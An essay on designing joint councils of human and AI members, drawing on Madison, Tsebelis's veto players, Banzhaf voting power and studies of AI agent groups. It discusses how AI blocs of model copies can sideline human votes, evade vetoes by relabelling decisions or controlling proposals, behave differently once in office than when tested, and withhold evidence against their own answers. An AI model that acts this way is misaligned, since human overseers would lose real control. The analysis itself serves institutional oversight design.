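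Madison also had doubts about an absolute veto, although it seemed the natural defence for a weak executive. He feared that its holder would be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The testers who approved most of the planted dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment also failed to use a veto, although inattention probably explains this better than timidity. Madison suggested linking the weaker branch to part of the stronger one, so that the weaker branch would have allies there. A council of four humans and five AI members could imitate this by letting the humans choose one of the five AI systems. The humans need only one AI vote to block a proposal, and they would be more likely to get it from a system they had picked.

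The same essay bears on the argument that an AI member could protect the public from corrupt officials. Madison described two ways to protect a minority from an unjust majority. The first was to create a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. He considered this a "precarious security", because such a power could side with the majority or turn against both sides. An AI member that no human can overrule is a power of this kind. Madison preferred the second way, which was to have so many different interests within society that an unjust majority would rarely form. For AI members, that would mean several systems with different operators and different aims, and even these might make correlated errors.

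### When one party holds every branch

The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that Madison's mechanism rarely works as he described. Politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch, so Congress does little to restrain a president of its own party. One party has controlled both branches more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. The courts don't make up for this, because judges generally uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or silently accepted, and a friendly Congress tends to do one or the other.

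The history fits this fairly well. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Congress investigated Watergate, domestic spying by the CIA and FBI, and the Iran-Contra affair while Democrats controlled it and a Republican was president. These cases are not a controlled comparison, because nobody can count the investigations that a Congress controlled by the president's party never opened. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, praised the article but thought parts of it were overstated. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican senator who tried, without notable success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president.

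A joint body can have the same weakness if one model or one company holds several seats. Suppose a review panel of three AI systems can cancel the council's decisions by majority vote. If two of the three run on the same model as the council's AI members, the panel will tend to approve whatever that model has already approved, even though the two bodies are formally separate. Copies of a model may also be more uniform than members of a party. A senator can break with her own party's president over conscience or local interests, but identical copies given the same instructions and papers will differ mostly by chance.

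A council that wants its AI members to check one another needs to vary both the model and the operator. Any hidden fault in a shared model will affect every member that runs on it, even if the copies belong to separate companies that can't change each other's. Different models may make different mistakes, but a company that runs all of them can still change them all at the same time.

Politicians protect party colleagues because they share an electoral fate. Copies of a model have no known stake in one another's success, and an operator can instruct one copy to look for errors in another's work. This may remove some of the bias, but it does not give the second copy any knowledge that the first lacked.

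A check between two sides requires each side to be united as well as opposed to the other. Legal scholar Gregory Elinson argues that disagreement within parties matters as much to the separation of powers as whether one party or two control the government. *Party divisions and separation of powers* (2020) gives an example from Donald Trump's first term, when divisions among Democrats delayed the House's impeachment inquiry by many months and narrowed the eventual charges, even though Democrats controlled the House.

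If the four AI members of the nine-seat council ran on one model, they would vote together like a perfectly disciplined party. They would then need only one human ally for a majority, so disagreement among the human members, though normal and often healthy, would shift power to the AI bloc.

Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party tools of oversight, such as the power to demand documents, even when one party controls both branches. That idea suits a body without a human veto, because human members who cannot stop a decision could still have the right to see the data and instructions behind an AI member's vote and to publish their objections. A court or parliament that can override the body from outside would then know what to examine.

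### Veto players on a policy line

Madison's theory concerns who can resist whom. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed a more exact theory of how the power to resist affects policy. In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), he defined a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change existing policy. Change becomes harder as veto players become more numerous, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each become more united.

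Suppose a joint body sets a policy that can take any value on a line, such as the percentage of a fund to invest abroad. Its human members prefer 3 and its AI members prefer 7. Each side votes for whichever of two options is closer to its preferred value, and accepts a proposal if the two are equally close. For an AI member, "prefers" means only that it votes this way.

If the existing policy is 5 and both sides hold a veto, the policy cannot change, because any lower number is worse for the AI members, who prefer 7, and any higher number is worse for the humans. If the existing policy is 9, both sides accept anything from 5 to 9. The humans would like to go below 5, but the AI members would veto that because it is further from 7 than 9 is. If the humans lose their veto and the AI members can pass proposals alone, policy moves to 7 in both cases.

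The result within the acceptable range depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a side that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will choose the point it likes best among those the other side will accept. Adding a third starting point, 1, gives these results:

| Existing policy | Acceptable to both sides | Humans propose | AI members propose | No human veto |
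|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 only | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In the last row, policy ends at 7 if the AI members make the proposal, whether or not the humans have a veto. The veto has no effect because the humans dislike 9 even more than 7. A body that keeps the human veto but lets AI members write every proposal can therefore lose much of the protection the veto was meant to provide. In the middle row, the outcome depends only on whether the humans have a veto, regardless of who makes the proposal.

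The human members will not usually agree on a single number. Suppose the five humans on the nine-seat council prefer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while the four AI members all prefer 7. Policy settles at 5, because all five humans would vote against anything higher, and the human at 5 would join the AI members against anything lower. The average human preference is 3, but the council adopts the view of the one human closest to the AI members. The other four humans could prefer any numbers below 5 without changing the result. If the council gives one human seat to another copy of the same model, policy moves to 7.

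Tsebelis takes no general position on whether fewer vetoes are better, because the answer depends on whether a person likes the existing policy and so wants it to be hard to change. On a body shared by humans and AI systems, the human veto makes a bad policy as hard to change as a good one. If both sides have vetoes and disagree for long enough, the body will also need a rule for resolving the deadlock.

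The European Community is an example of what happens when vetoes disappear. Until 1987, each government could in practice block a decision in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting, which set a threshold between a simple majority and unanimity. Tsebelis writes that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. But governments had signed the Act because they wanted that market, so the new voting rule was probably not the only cause.

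The United States provides an apparent counterexample. David Mayhew found in 1991 that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled the branches as when one party controlled them all. Tsebelis explains this by the filibuster, which lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills. The minority party has usually had that many seats, so important laws needed support from both parties even under unified government. This explanation is plausible, and it shows that a procedural rule can create a veto that the constitution does not mention, so counting vetoes from the main voting rule alone can miss some.

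Decision-makers can also get round a veto by using another procedure. When President Mitterrand of France faced a hostile majority in parliament, he refused to sign its government's decrees. The majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not block. If a joint body gave humans a veto over its formal resolutions but not over its instructions to staff, a majority could likewise avoid the veto by issuing an instruction instead of a resolution.

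### Vetoes that add no check

Tsebelis also shows that a new veto player has no effect if its position lies between those of two existing veto players, because it accepts anything that both of them accept. He calls such a player "absorbed". Suppose the humans at 3 and the AI members at 7 each have a veto, and the body gives another veto to an AI auditor at 5. If the existing policy is at 9, the humans and the AI members would agree only to values from 5 to 9. The auditor would accept anything from 1 to 9, so it would never block a change that the others support. An auditor at 8 would accept only values from 7 to 9, so it would block some changes that the others support.

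For the same reason, four AI members that all prefer 7 count as one veto player, so a body gains nothing by giving each of them a veto. Tsebelis would likewise count one veto player instead of three if one disciplined party held the American presidency and both chambers of Congress. His reasoning gives Levinson and Pildes's argument a more formal basis.

AI members with extreme positions can add a check where moderate ones add none, but they also block more changes, including good ones. The rule is also limited because it assumes that all the players know how a proposal will turn out and disagree only about what they want. An auditor at 5 might notice that a proposal described as a 6 would really produce a 12. Catching that mistake would make the auditor useful even though its preferences made no difference.

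### Second opinions

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, analyses checks of this second kind in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design* (2011). He treats judicial review, two-chamber parliaments and the separation of powers as ways to require lawmakers to get a second opinion, or at least allow them to. A second opinion can help even when everyone wants the same result, because the second group may see something the first missed. Vermeule weighs this benefit against the drawbacks and argues that decision-makers sometimes seek second opinions when they should not.

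Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves 20% of bad proposals and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones. If a proposal needs approval from two such reviewers who err independently, the share of bad proposals that pass falls from 20% to 4%, but the share of good proposals that pass also falls, from 80% to 64%. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same errors, the second review adds work without changing the outcome.

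Asking for a third opinion only when the first two differ requires fewer reviews than always asking for three. With the reviewers above, a third opinion would be necessary in 32% of cases, and the error rate would be 10.4% for good and bad proposals alike. The hybrid confirmation tree uses this method, with a second human deciding when the first human and an AI system disagree. In *Appellate Panels and Second Opinions*, Saul Levmore recommends something similar for courts of appeal, which often use three judges from the start. One judge would review the lower court's decision, and a second would join only if the first wanted to reverse it.

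Second opinions can also guard against haste. Vermeule (2014), in *The Risks of Deliberation*, describes them as a precaution against lawmakers who act out of passion or prejudice. Humans may calm down between two votes, but the same version of an AI model, given the same instructions and documents, will probably give much the same answer a month later. A second AI vote therefore adds little unless the facts have changed or a different model casts it. Vermeule proposed that the US Supreme Court should have to decide a point twice before it becomes binding law. A joint body could adopt a similar rule for its most important decisions and require a different AI model in the second round.

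The human members could offer a second opinion without a veto if they had the right to send a proposal back for one more vote, with their reasons attached, and the body kept the power to pass it again. This would help if the first vote contained a mistake that the AI members could recognise once someone pointed it out, but not if the two sides wanted different things, as they do on the policy line.

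### A simulated government of AI agents

In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) tested whether institutions restrain AI agents. They simulated a small state with 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. No human took part. The researchers gave the agents detailed life stories with traumas, fears and hidden agendas. Each run lasted ten legislative sessions and included two crises. The first was a 40% budget shortfall in the fourth session, and the second was a water shortage in the ninth, with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

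The researchers reported three versions of the state, all with first-past-the-post elections. The first had a minimal charter with weak enforcement and unmoderated debate. The second had a fuller charter, with instructions for the legislators and the executive to include minorities, state trade-offs openly and put public welfare first. The third added the AI mediator, which looked for common ground and proposed compromises. Software scanned the agents' speech and writing for signs that they were trying to entrench their power, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate, and combined these signs into a "power-preservation index".

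| | Minimal charter, free debate | Fuller charter, free debate | Fuller charter, mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-preservation index | 1.85 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Policies enacted | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Policy stability | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Citizen welfare | −0.21 | 0.05 | 0.18 |

The fuller charter halved the index, and the mediator halved it again. Madison doubted that written limits would work because they were external to the officials, who could ignore them. In the simulation, the researchers put the charter into the agents' prompts, so it became part of the instructions that produced each agent's behaviour. The result is therefore better evidence that language models follow instructions than that written rules can restrain a model whose aims conflict with those rules. No version gave one group of agents a new veto over another, so the simulation did not test Madison's own remedy.

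The index also measures language, and an agent told to respect minorities will probably use fewer of the phrases the software looks for, whatever it would do with real power. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the index can miss subtle manipulation and that they ran each version only a few times.

The mediator's effect on the number of policies is easier to apply to a joint body. If the starting point on the policy line is 9, many changes would satisfy both sides, but they still have to find one. A mediator can help them find it without having a vote or a veto. If the starting point is 5, a mediator can't help because no change is acceptable to both sides.

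### AI as a fourth actor

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) extend the theory from branches of government to society as a whole. They argue that lawmakers go wrong by treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure. They think some advanced systems now work as a fourth actor alongside the people, the state and enterprises, and that society needs checks and balances among all four. They base this on what the systems do, such as screening job applicants and deciding on loans, not on any claim that the systems are persons or have experiences.

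The framework distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. An AI member's vote gives it authoritative power, the power to make binding decisions. If the same system also prepares the papers for each meeting, it has epistemic power too, because it influences what the other members know. A council could take away the system's vote without reducing its epistemic power. The framework therefore usefully corrects the blocking test, which counts only votes.

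It is less clear that AI is a separate actor. Most advanced systems belong to companies, which train them and can switch them off. If a system acts as its company wishes, counting it as a fourth actor counts the company twice, and in Tsebelis's terms the company absorbs it. A system is better described as a separate actor when it behaves in ways that its operator did not intend and cannot easily correct. The paper makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how often that happens. Its proposals also assume a liberal democracy with a market economy, so they apply less easily to a state that owns both the AI system and the institutions that are supposed to check it.

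### Where the comparison with human institutions fails

Virginia's early constitution barred any person from exercising the powers of more than one branch at the same time. The rule is easy to apply to a human, but it is unclear what counts as the same person when copies of an AI model can vote on a council and hear appeals at the same moment. If each running copy counts separately, the rule forbids almost nothing. If all copies of a model count as one person, an operator could avoid the rule by making a slightly altered version. Treating everything from one operator as one person would be stricter, but some governments might then struggle to find enough suppliers.

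Copying AI systems also weakens Madison's preferred protection, the variety of interests in a large society. A larger human population usually includes more kinds of people, but a council that grows from four AI members to forty may gain no variety if the new members are copies.

An operator can change the aims of every copy of a model with one update, and the other members may not notice. This has no real human equivalent, since bribing or threatening a judge takes effort, may leave witnesses and works on one judge at a time. A developer that finds a bias in a model can also try to remove it from every copy, which nobody can do with a bench of judges. Before an appointment, an institution can test a model, unlike a human candidate, on thousands of imagined abuses of power, although the model may behave differently in office.

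The threat of replacement may not deter an AI member of a council as it would a human one. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, takes from institutional economics the idea that rules can change the consequences of people's choices without changing their preferences. Property rights, for example, make theft less attractive than trade without making anyone less greedy. Chai applies this to the competing parts of a single AI system, whose designer can set the consequences that each part faces. A council has less control over its AI members. It can remove one, publish its mistakes or refuse to reappoint it, but these penalties deter only a system that takes them into account when it votes. A model may have no lasting memory of its past votes, and its replacement may be the same model under another name.

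Punishment can still work indirectly, because the operator, unlike the model, has money and customers to lose. Fines and bad publicity can give the operator a reason to correct the AI member. But this makes the AI member more responsive to its operator's interests, and Madison wanted each branch to be independent of such pressure.

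## How can seats, votes and thresholds be arranged?

Madison wanted every branch of government to have the means to resist the others. On a joint body, each side's ability to resist the other depends on how many seats it has, whether humans and AI members vote together or separately, and how many votes a decision needs. We can mostly calculate what each arrangement allows, but how AI members would behave under it is much less certain, because most of the relevant experiments used groups of only AI agents.

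*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, distinguishes three ways of combining human and AI decisions: people delegate a decision completely to AI, one side acts after the other, or the organisation aggregates decisions from both. The table below shows the main structures a joint body could build from these, and who can block a decision in each. Every row except the last assumes five humans and a bloc of four AI members.

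| Structure | Humans who can block a decision | What the AI members can block |
|---|---|---|
| One mixed chamber, five of nine votes | All five together | Anything that fewer than five humans support |
| Separate chambers, a majority needed in each | Any three | Anything |
| Division by subject | Any three on human subjects, nobody on AI subjects | Anything on AI subjects, nothing on human ones |
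| AI members propose, humans choose or reject | Any three | Anything, by not proposing it |
| Humans propose by majority, AI members choose or reject | Any three, by refusing to propose it | Anything |
| Four humans, with an AI casting vote | Any three | Only proposals on which the humans tie |

None of these structures gives a single human a veto. An outside override can exist alongside any of them.

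### One mixed chamber

*HybridQuestion* (2026) describes a real vote in which 30 people at graduate level and 70 AI agents cut a list of 100 research questions to 30. Each voter could approve any number of questions, and every vote had equal weight. Any question that all 70 agents approved would therefore rank above any question that only the humans approved. The vote only produced a shortlist, and the researchers could presumably have ignored it.

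Giving AI agents different specialisms and backgrounds may not make their votes independent. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested groups of AI agents that began with different evidence and positions. After discussion, the majority's view matched the answer that the underlying model gave when asked directly, generally in 65% to 76% of cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, but the result is still a reason to treat copies of one model as a voting bloc, even when they have different roles.

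A choice among several options can weaken the humans further. Suppose three humans favour plan A, two favour plan B, and a bloc of four AI members favours plan C, which every human likes least. If the plan with the most votes wins, C wins, although the humans could have defeated it in a yes-or-no vote. Comparing the plans in pairs and choosing the one that beats each of the others avoids this result, because A and B would each beat C by five votes to four. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) adopts such a rule for a proposed economy of AI agents. It cites a survey of 52 designs for teams of AI agents, in 68% of which either one agent decided or the option with the most votes won. Pairwise comparison requires every member to rank all the options, and sometimes no option beats all the others.

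### Two chambers that must agree

If the five humans and four AI members vote in separate chambers, and a decision needs a majority in each, any three humans or any two AI members can block it. Two AI members are enough because a majority of four is three.

If the AI members vote as a bloc, this two-chamber structure gives the same results as a single chamber with a threshold of seven, since both require the bloc and at least three humans. The results can differ when the AI members disagree. Five humans and two AI members could pass a proposal in the single chamber but would lose in the AI chamber. Three humans and three AI members would carry both chambers, but their six votes would fall short in the single chamber.

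*Means as Ends* sets out the older debate over parliaments with two chambers. Opponents argue that two chambers can blame each other, while voters know whom to remove if there is only one. Defenders accept that a second chamber may often stop useful measures, but consider this a minor drawback. If one chamber were made up of AI systems, blame would be easier to shift, because voters could not punish that chamber at an election. Human members who privately opposed a popular measure could vote for it and rely on the AI members to reject it.

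### Division by subject

A body can avoid many joint votes by assigning some subjects to its human members and others to its AI members. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) divides decisions by risk. AI systems decide low-risk routine matters alone, propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only support human decisions when it is high, as with surgical robots. Under this arrangement, the human members have a full veto over high-risk matters but none over routine ones.

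Törnberg proposes seven principles for institutions of AI agents. Under one of them, human direction, people keep authority over collective purposes and acceptable risks, and must answer to those affected, while the agents choose how to pursue the purposes. On a health board, this would mean that AI members could vote on how to shorten waiting times, but not on whether shorter waits matter more than lower taxes. Törnberg warns that a fixed goal can lead agents to optimise it narrowly and neglect whatever nobody measures.

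AgentCity follows a similar division. AI agents write operational rules on matters such as budgets and deadlines, software carries them out, and humans set the basic rules and judge disputes. Humans can limit the agents in advance and impose sanctions afterwards, but they don't vote on each operational rule. The design comes from the NetX Foundation, where both authors work. AI agents may write rules less efficiently than the design assumes. In *Building Political Superintelligence*, a political economist describes asking a group of AI agents to govern themselves. Their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000, and they did almost nothing else of substance.

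The main difficulty with dividing decisions by subject is determining which subject a question belongs to. For example, if the humans on a hospital board decide whether to close wards and the AI members decide what supplies to order, the AI members can in effect close a ward by no longer ordering supplies for it. If the humans settle all disputes about who should decide a question, they can claim any question they like. Giving that power to the AI members instead lets them avoid the human veto by relabelling a decision.

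*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on administrative law. Government agencies usually know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review their decisions, and they may drift from their original goals. The law therefore limits what a legislature may delegate and when, and sets procedures the agency must follow. A joint body could likewise narrowly list the subjects its AI members may decide and let a court settle disputes about the list. This would take time, and unforeseen questions would wait for a human vote.

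### One side proposes and the other chooses

In a common arrangement, AI systems generate options and people pick one, which Shrestha and colleagues would classify as sequential decision-making. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), people who had worked on projects with AI reported who had proposed each option and who had chosen it. An AI system proposed and a human chose in 55.4% of decisions about methods. Humans made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods, whoever had proposed the option, and in 93.4% of decisions about goals. These figures are self-reported and do not concern votes on a shared body.

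People may even prefer options written by an AI system. *Agora* (2026) describes work by Tessler and colleagues in which participants seeking common ground often preferred an AI system's consensus statements to those written by human mediators, partly because the AI system's statements seemed clearer and more impartial.

But the right to choose can give members little influence if somebody else writes the list of options. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. On Tsebelis's policy line, with the existing policy at 9, the AI members got the 7 they preferred by making the only offer. If they had offered a list of 7, 7.5 and 8 instead, the humans would still have chosen 7.

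The humans could prevent this if they had the right to add their own options, though they would need the time and expertise to write them. They also need an option to reject the whole list, because without one they must choose something the AI members proposed and have no veto.

When humans propose and AI members choose, the result depends on how many humans must back a proposal. If three must agree, the human majority can keep any measure off the list. If one is enough, that human and the AI bloc can overrule the other four, as they can in the mixed chamber. Having humans propose also makes less use of an AI system's ability to search through many possible policies.

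### An AI casting vote

A panel of four humans could let an AI member vote only when they tie two against two. Three humans can then pass or block anything. This gives the AI system the same power as a fifth ordinary seat would if decisions needed three votes, because in both cases its vote matters only when the humans are evenly split. On a panel with an odd number of humans, a tie-breaking AI member could vote only if somebody was absent or abstained.

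An AI member that votes only to break ties would decide the questions on which the humans disagreed most, and many of those will concern values instead of facts. Human members might also let a tie happen to avoid responsibility for an unpopular decision. Treating a tie as a rejection would reduce that temptation, but it would also remove the AI member's role and make existing policy harder to change.

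### The Banzhaf index

The number of seats is a poor measure of influence. The Banzhaf index instead measures how often a vote decides the outcome. Lionel Penrose proposed the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Annexations and Alliances*, define it in two steps. Imagine that every voter votes yes or no at random, with equal probability and independently of the others. A voter's absolute Banzhaf power is the probability that the other votes are so divided that this voter decides the result. If *n* voters take part and one of them is decisive in *η* of the possible patterns of the other votes, that voter's power is

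*η* / 2<sup>*n* − 1</sup>.

The Banzhaf index is the voter's share of the total, or *η* divided by the sum of every voter's *η*.

On the nine-seat council, a member decides the outcome when exactly four of the other eight vote yes, which happens in 70 of the 256 possible voting patterns, or 27%. This is the same for all nine members, so each has a voting power index of one ninth, and the four AI members together have 44% of the voting power.

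If the four AI members vote as a bloc, they act as a single voter with four votes, alongside five humans with one vote each. The bloc decides the outcome unless the humans are unanimous, so it is decisive in 30 of the 32 ways the humans can vote. Each human is decisive only when the other four humans all vote against the bloc, which happens in two patterns. That makes 30 + (5 × 2) = 40 decisive votes in total, so the bloc has 75% of the voting power and each human has 5%.

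The bloc need not include all four AI members to reduce the others' influence. *Voting power and voting blocs* studies how power changes with the size of a bloc in a body of 100 members. The same method gives these figures for the nine-seat council, where any AI member outside the bloc votes independently:

| AI members in the bloc | How often the bloc decides | How often each other member decides |
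|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bloc) | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

Felsenthal and Machover show that when two voters merge into a bloc, its absolute power always equals the sum of theirs, but the merger can leave a third voter with no power. This happens to the humans on the nine-seat council if an AI system takes over one human seat and all five AI members vote together. The bloc then has the five votes it needs, so the four humans' votes can never change the outcome.

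### Can the humans form a bloc too?

The five humans could respond to the AI bloc by forming their own. Felsenthal and Machover call a bloc with an internal voting rule an alliance, and argue that joining benefits a voter only if the voter has more influence through the alliance than alone. Suppose the five humans vote among themselves first, then all vote with their majority. Their five votes are enough to pass or block any proposal. Each human decides the internal vote when the other four split two to two, which happens in six of their 16 possible voting patterns. That gives each human a deciding vote 37.5% of the time, compared with 6% without the alliance.

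If five humans on a council with four AI members agree to vote together as most of them decide, a majority of the humans gains a veto without any change to the council's rules. But two humans who lose the internal vote by three to two could break the agreement, join the four AI members and win by six to three. The agreement is therefore least secure when the humans are most divided. If it holds, the AI members' votes never affect the outcome, so they are effectively advisers. Four humans on a council with five AI members cannot use the same method, because they have only four of the nine votes.

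### What the index leaves out

In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) used American and European election results to test the assumption that people vote at random, as if by tossing a coin, and rejected it. With *n* voters, random voting implies that the chance of casting a decisive vote is proportional to 1/√*n*, but in the data it was roughly proportional to 1/*n*.

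*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* supports such measures with a laboratory experiment. Participants with different numbers of votes bargained in online chat rooms, where they could trade support but most other political influences were absent. Two standard indices reflected the participants' power. The two findings are compatible because the index describes the power that the rules alone provide, while election results also reflect what voters want.

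The difference could be large for a joint body. If each of the nine members independently votes yes on 90% of proposals rather than 50%, the chance that any one member faces a four-four split among the other eight falls from 27% to less than 0.5%. On a board like Samruk-Kazyna's, where SKAI and the other directors approved nearly everything, the index would give almost no information about who influenced decisions.

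AI members may also vote alike often but not always. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to such teams. In a simple version, the four AI members vote as a bloc on half of the proposals and independently on the rest. Each human then decides the outcome about 17% of the time, midway between the figures for independent voting and for a permanent bloc. A council could record how often its AI members agree and use that data in place of the assumed probabilities.

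### Raising the threshold

With a higher threshold, the AI bloc needs more human support. The table below gives the results for the nine-seat council. Its last two columns use the Coleman index (described in *Voting in the European Union*), which is the share of all possible voting patterns that pass a proposal.

| Votes needed | Bloc's voting power | Each human's voting power | Humans needed to block | Patterns that pass, AI bloc | Patterns that pass, all independent |
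|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 5% | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 57% | 9% | 4 | 41% | 25% |
| 7 | 35% | 13% | 3 | 25% | 9% |

At a threshold of seven, the bloc's vote decides the outcome when at least three humans vote yes, which happens in 16 of the 32 patterns of human votes. Each human's vote decides the outcome in six patterns, when the bloc and exactly two of the other humans vote yes. That makes 30 for the five humans together, so the bloc's share is 16/46, or about 35%.

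A majority of the humans can now always block a proposal, but so can the bloc, since even five united humans fall two votes short of passing one without it. The bloc's index score fell from 75% to 35% despite this new veto, because the index combines the power to pass decisions, much of which the bloc has lost, with the power to stop them. The bloc's veto would also make reform harder.

Whether that cost is acceptable depends on which mistakes are worse. Li and Hai compare the two kinds of mistake with the ratio

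(share of bad proposals × cost of approving one) / (share of good proposals × cost of rejecting one).

The best voting threshold rises with the ratio of the expected harm from approving bad proposals to the expected harm from rejecting good ones. If one proposal in ten is bad, this ratio reaches 1 only when approving a bad proposal does nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. A council could therefore require seven votes to sell a power station and five to repaint it, because a bad sale would do much more harm.

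Li and Hai tested this on panels of AI models that checked facts, mathematics and computer code. Simple majority voting gave an average loss of 60.3 on their scale. Choosing the threshold by how harmful mistakes would be, while assuming that models err independently, reduced the loss to 52.5. Accounting for correlated errors reduced it only slightly more, to 50.8, but changed the threshold in 41% of cases. If models share more errors on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can even be a weaker sign of quality than less-than-unanimous approval. The panels had no human members, and every question had a known answer, so a council would have to estimate the harm from mistakes and the error rates itself.

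### Counting copies as one vote

Alternatively, a body can limit how many votes one model or family of models may cast. If the nine-seat council counts its AI bloc as one vote, there are six votes in total and a majority is four. Any three humans can then block a proposal, and any four can pass one. The bloc's voting power falls from 75% to 17%. Unlike the threshold of seven, this rule gives the AI bloc no veto.

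Giving the AI model one vote makes the council less accurate if the model is better than the humans. In the earlier example, where each human was right 70% of the time and the shared model 90%, the council was right 91.5% of the time. With one vote for the model, it would be right about 88% of the time if good and bad proposals were equally common. A council that cared more about human control than accuracy might accept that.

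The evidence supports the rule for copies of one model. When Li and Hai asked the same model the same question several times, its votes were almost identical, and a majority of three runs was hardly better than one. The case is weaker for different models from the same family. After adjusting for the models' ability and the type of task, Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to one family and making the same errors on bad proposals. A family limit could therefore exclude a useful second opinion while allowing two votes to models from different companies that make the same mistakes. Setting the limit by measured agreement would be more accurate, but the body would have to measure it again whenever an operator changed a model.

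### Taking models from different operators

Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording which model produced each judgement. *Rapid fire governance*, an unsigned proposal for reforming democracy, would similarly have several organisations build separate AI systems that audit one another, so that an abuse would go unnoticed only if every system failed at once.

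Requiring different operators keeps one company from controlling several votes. If four operators each control one vote on the nine-seat council, bribing or threatening one of them changes one vote instead of four. The rule protects less against shared mistakes. Errors are strongly correlated even among leading models from different companies, so several could fail together more often than the proposal assumes.

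Each additional AI operator requires another contract and security review, and may see confidential papers. A council that wants a different operator for each AI seat may have to accept a weaker model for the fourth. It can reduce these problems by requiring different operators only where AI votes could decide the outcome, and using a single model for advice.

### Voting before discussion

AI members built on different models can still become a voting bloc if they see one another's answers before they vote. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of AI agents with groups of humans and found that the agents followed their peers' answers more closely than the humans did. This helped the AI groups when the majority was better informed, but when it was worse informed, a group could quickly lose its best answer.

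Törnberg therefore proposes recording each reviewer's judgement before that reviewer sees the others. On the nine-seat council, every member would submit a sealed vote, so that no AI member could copy another and no human could see the AI members' votes before voting.

If the sealed votes were final, the council would lose whatever its members could learn from one another. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, calculate when discussion among AI agents can correct a mistaken majority. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority it sees hides its view with probability *c*. An agent that hides its view then adopts the majority's answer with probability *a*. When agents do speak up, others reconsider, and *γ* measures how much more often this corrects wrong answers than spoils right ones. A small correct minority can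 win over the rest only if

*c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. If agents hide their disagreement more often than that, the correct minority shrinks each round until it disappears.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with tasks in which agents held different clues and had to combine them to find the answer. Discussion helped less as a group's rate of hidden disagreement rose further above its limit. Agents hid less disagreement when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. But models that reason at length before answering stayed above the limit under every instruction, because they adopted the majority's answer so readily. Honest disagreement is therefore not enough if the other members won't change their minds or change them too easily.

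A council can get some of the benefits of both sealed voting and discussion by voting twice. Members cast a sealed vote, see the result, discuss it and vote again, and only the second vote counts. The first vote preserves a record of disagreement, and comparing the two shows which members changed sides. Voting twice takes longer, so it suits setting a budget better than responding to a cyberattack. People may also defend their first vote to avoid looking inconsistent. That is a reason to keep the human members' first votes secret, even from one another, and publish only the total.

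### Publishing reasons

Törnberg's principle of accountable authority requires a body to record its decisions and the reasons for them, and to let people appeal. Published reasons could help a court or an outvoted human member find a mistake that the vote count does not show. Appeals also need judges who do not share the original members' biases, so an appeal from one copy of a model to another would achieve little.

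A language model can write a plausible reason for almost any vote, and that reason may leave out what matters most. Mansuri and colleagues found that reasoning models tended to disclose evidence for their answer and withhold evidence against it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved the joint performance of people and AI systems. A council could therefore require each AI member to publish its reasons and the strongest evidence against its vote, and give human members time to check both.

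Openness also has drawbacks. Törnberg warns that it can help AI agents coordinate in ways nobody authorised, since each can read what the others did and adjust to it. Members who know their record will be scored may also vote with the majority to protect it. If the humans vote by secret ballot, publishing their signed reasons would reveal how they voted. The council could publish each AI member's vote and reasons but only the total of the human votes, with unsigned reasons for and against. That would protect the humans from pressure, but the public could no longer tell which of them had given the AI bloc its fifth vote.

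## Who has the last word, and who controls the AI members?

Seats and thresholds determine who wins a vote. The losers may still get their way if they can interpret the charter, withhold money or replace the winners, and a company that runs AI members may be able to change how those members vote. British constitutional history offers evidence on one way to settle such disputes, and laboratories and a government institute have tested whether AI models recognise when they are being tested. The rest of this section relies on arithmetic and argument, because no joint body is known to have had a dispute over its own rules.

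### The parts of final authority

Final authority over a body consists of at least six powers, which different people or institutions can hold. The last column of the table lists suggested holders for a body whose human members have no veto over ordinary decisions.

| Power | What its holder can do | Possible holder |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a tie | Decide the result when votes are equal | A human chair, an AI member, or nobody if ties count as rejections |
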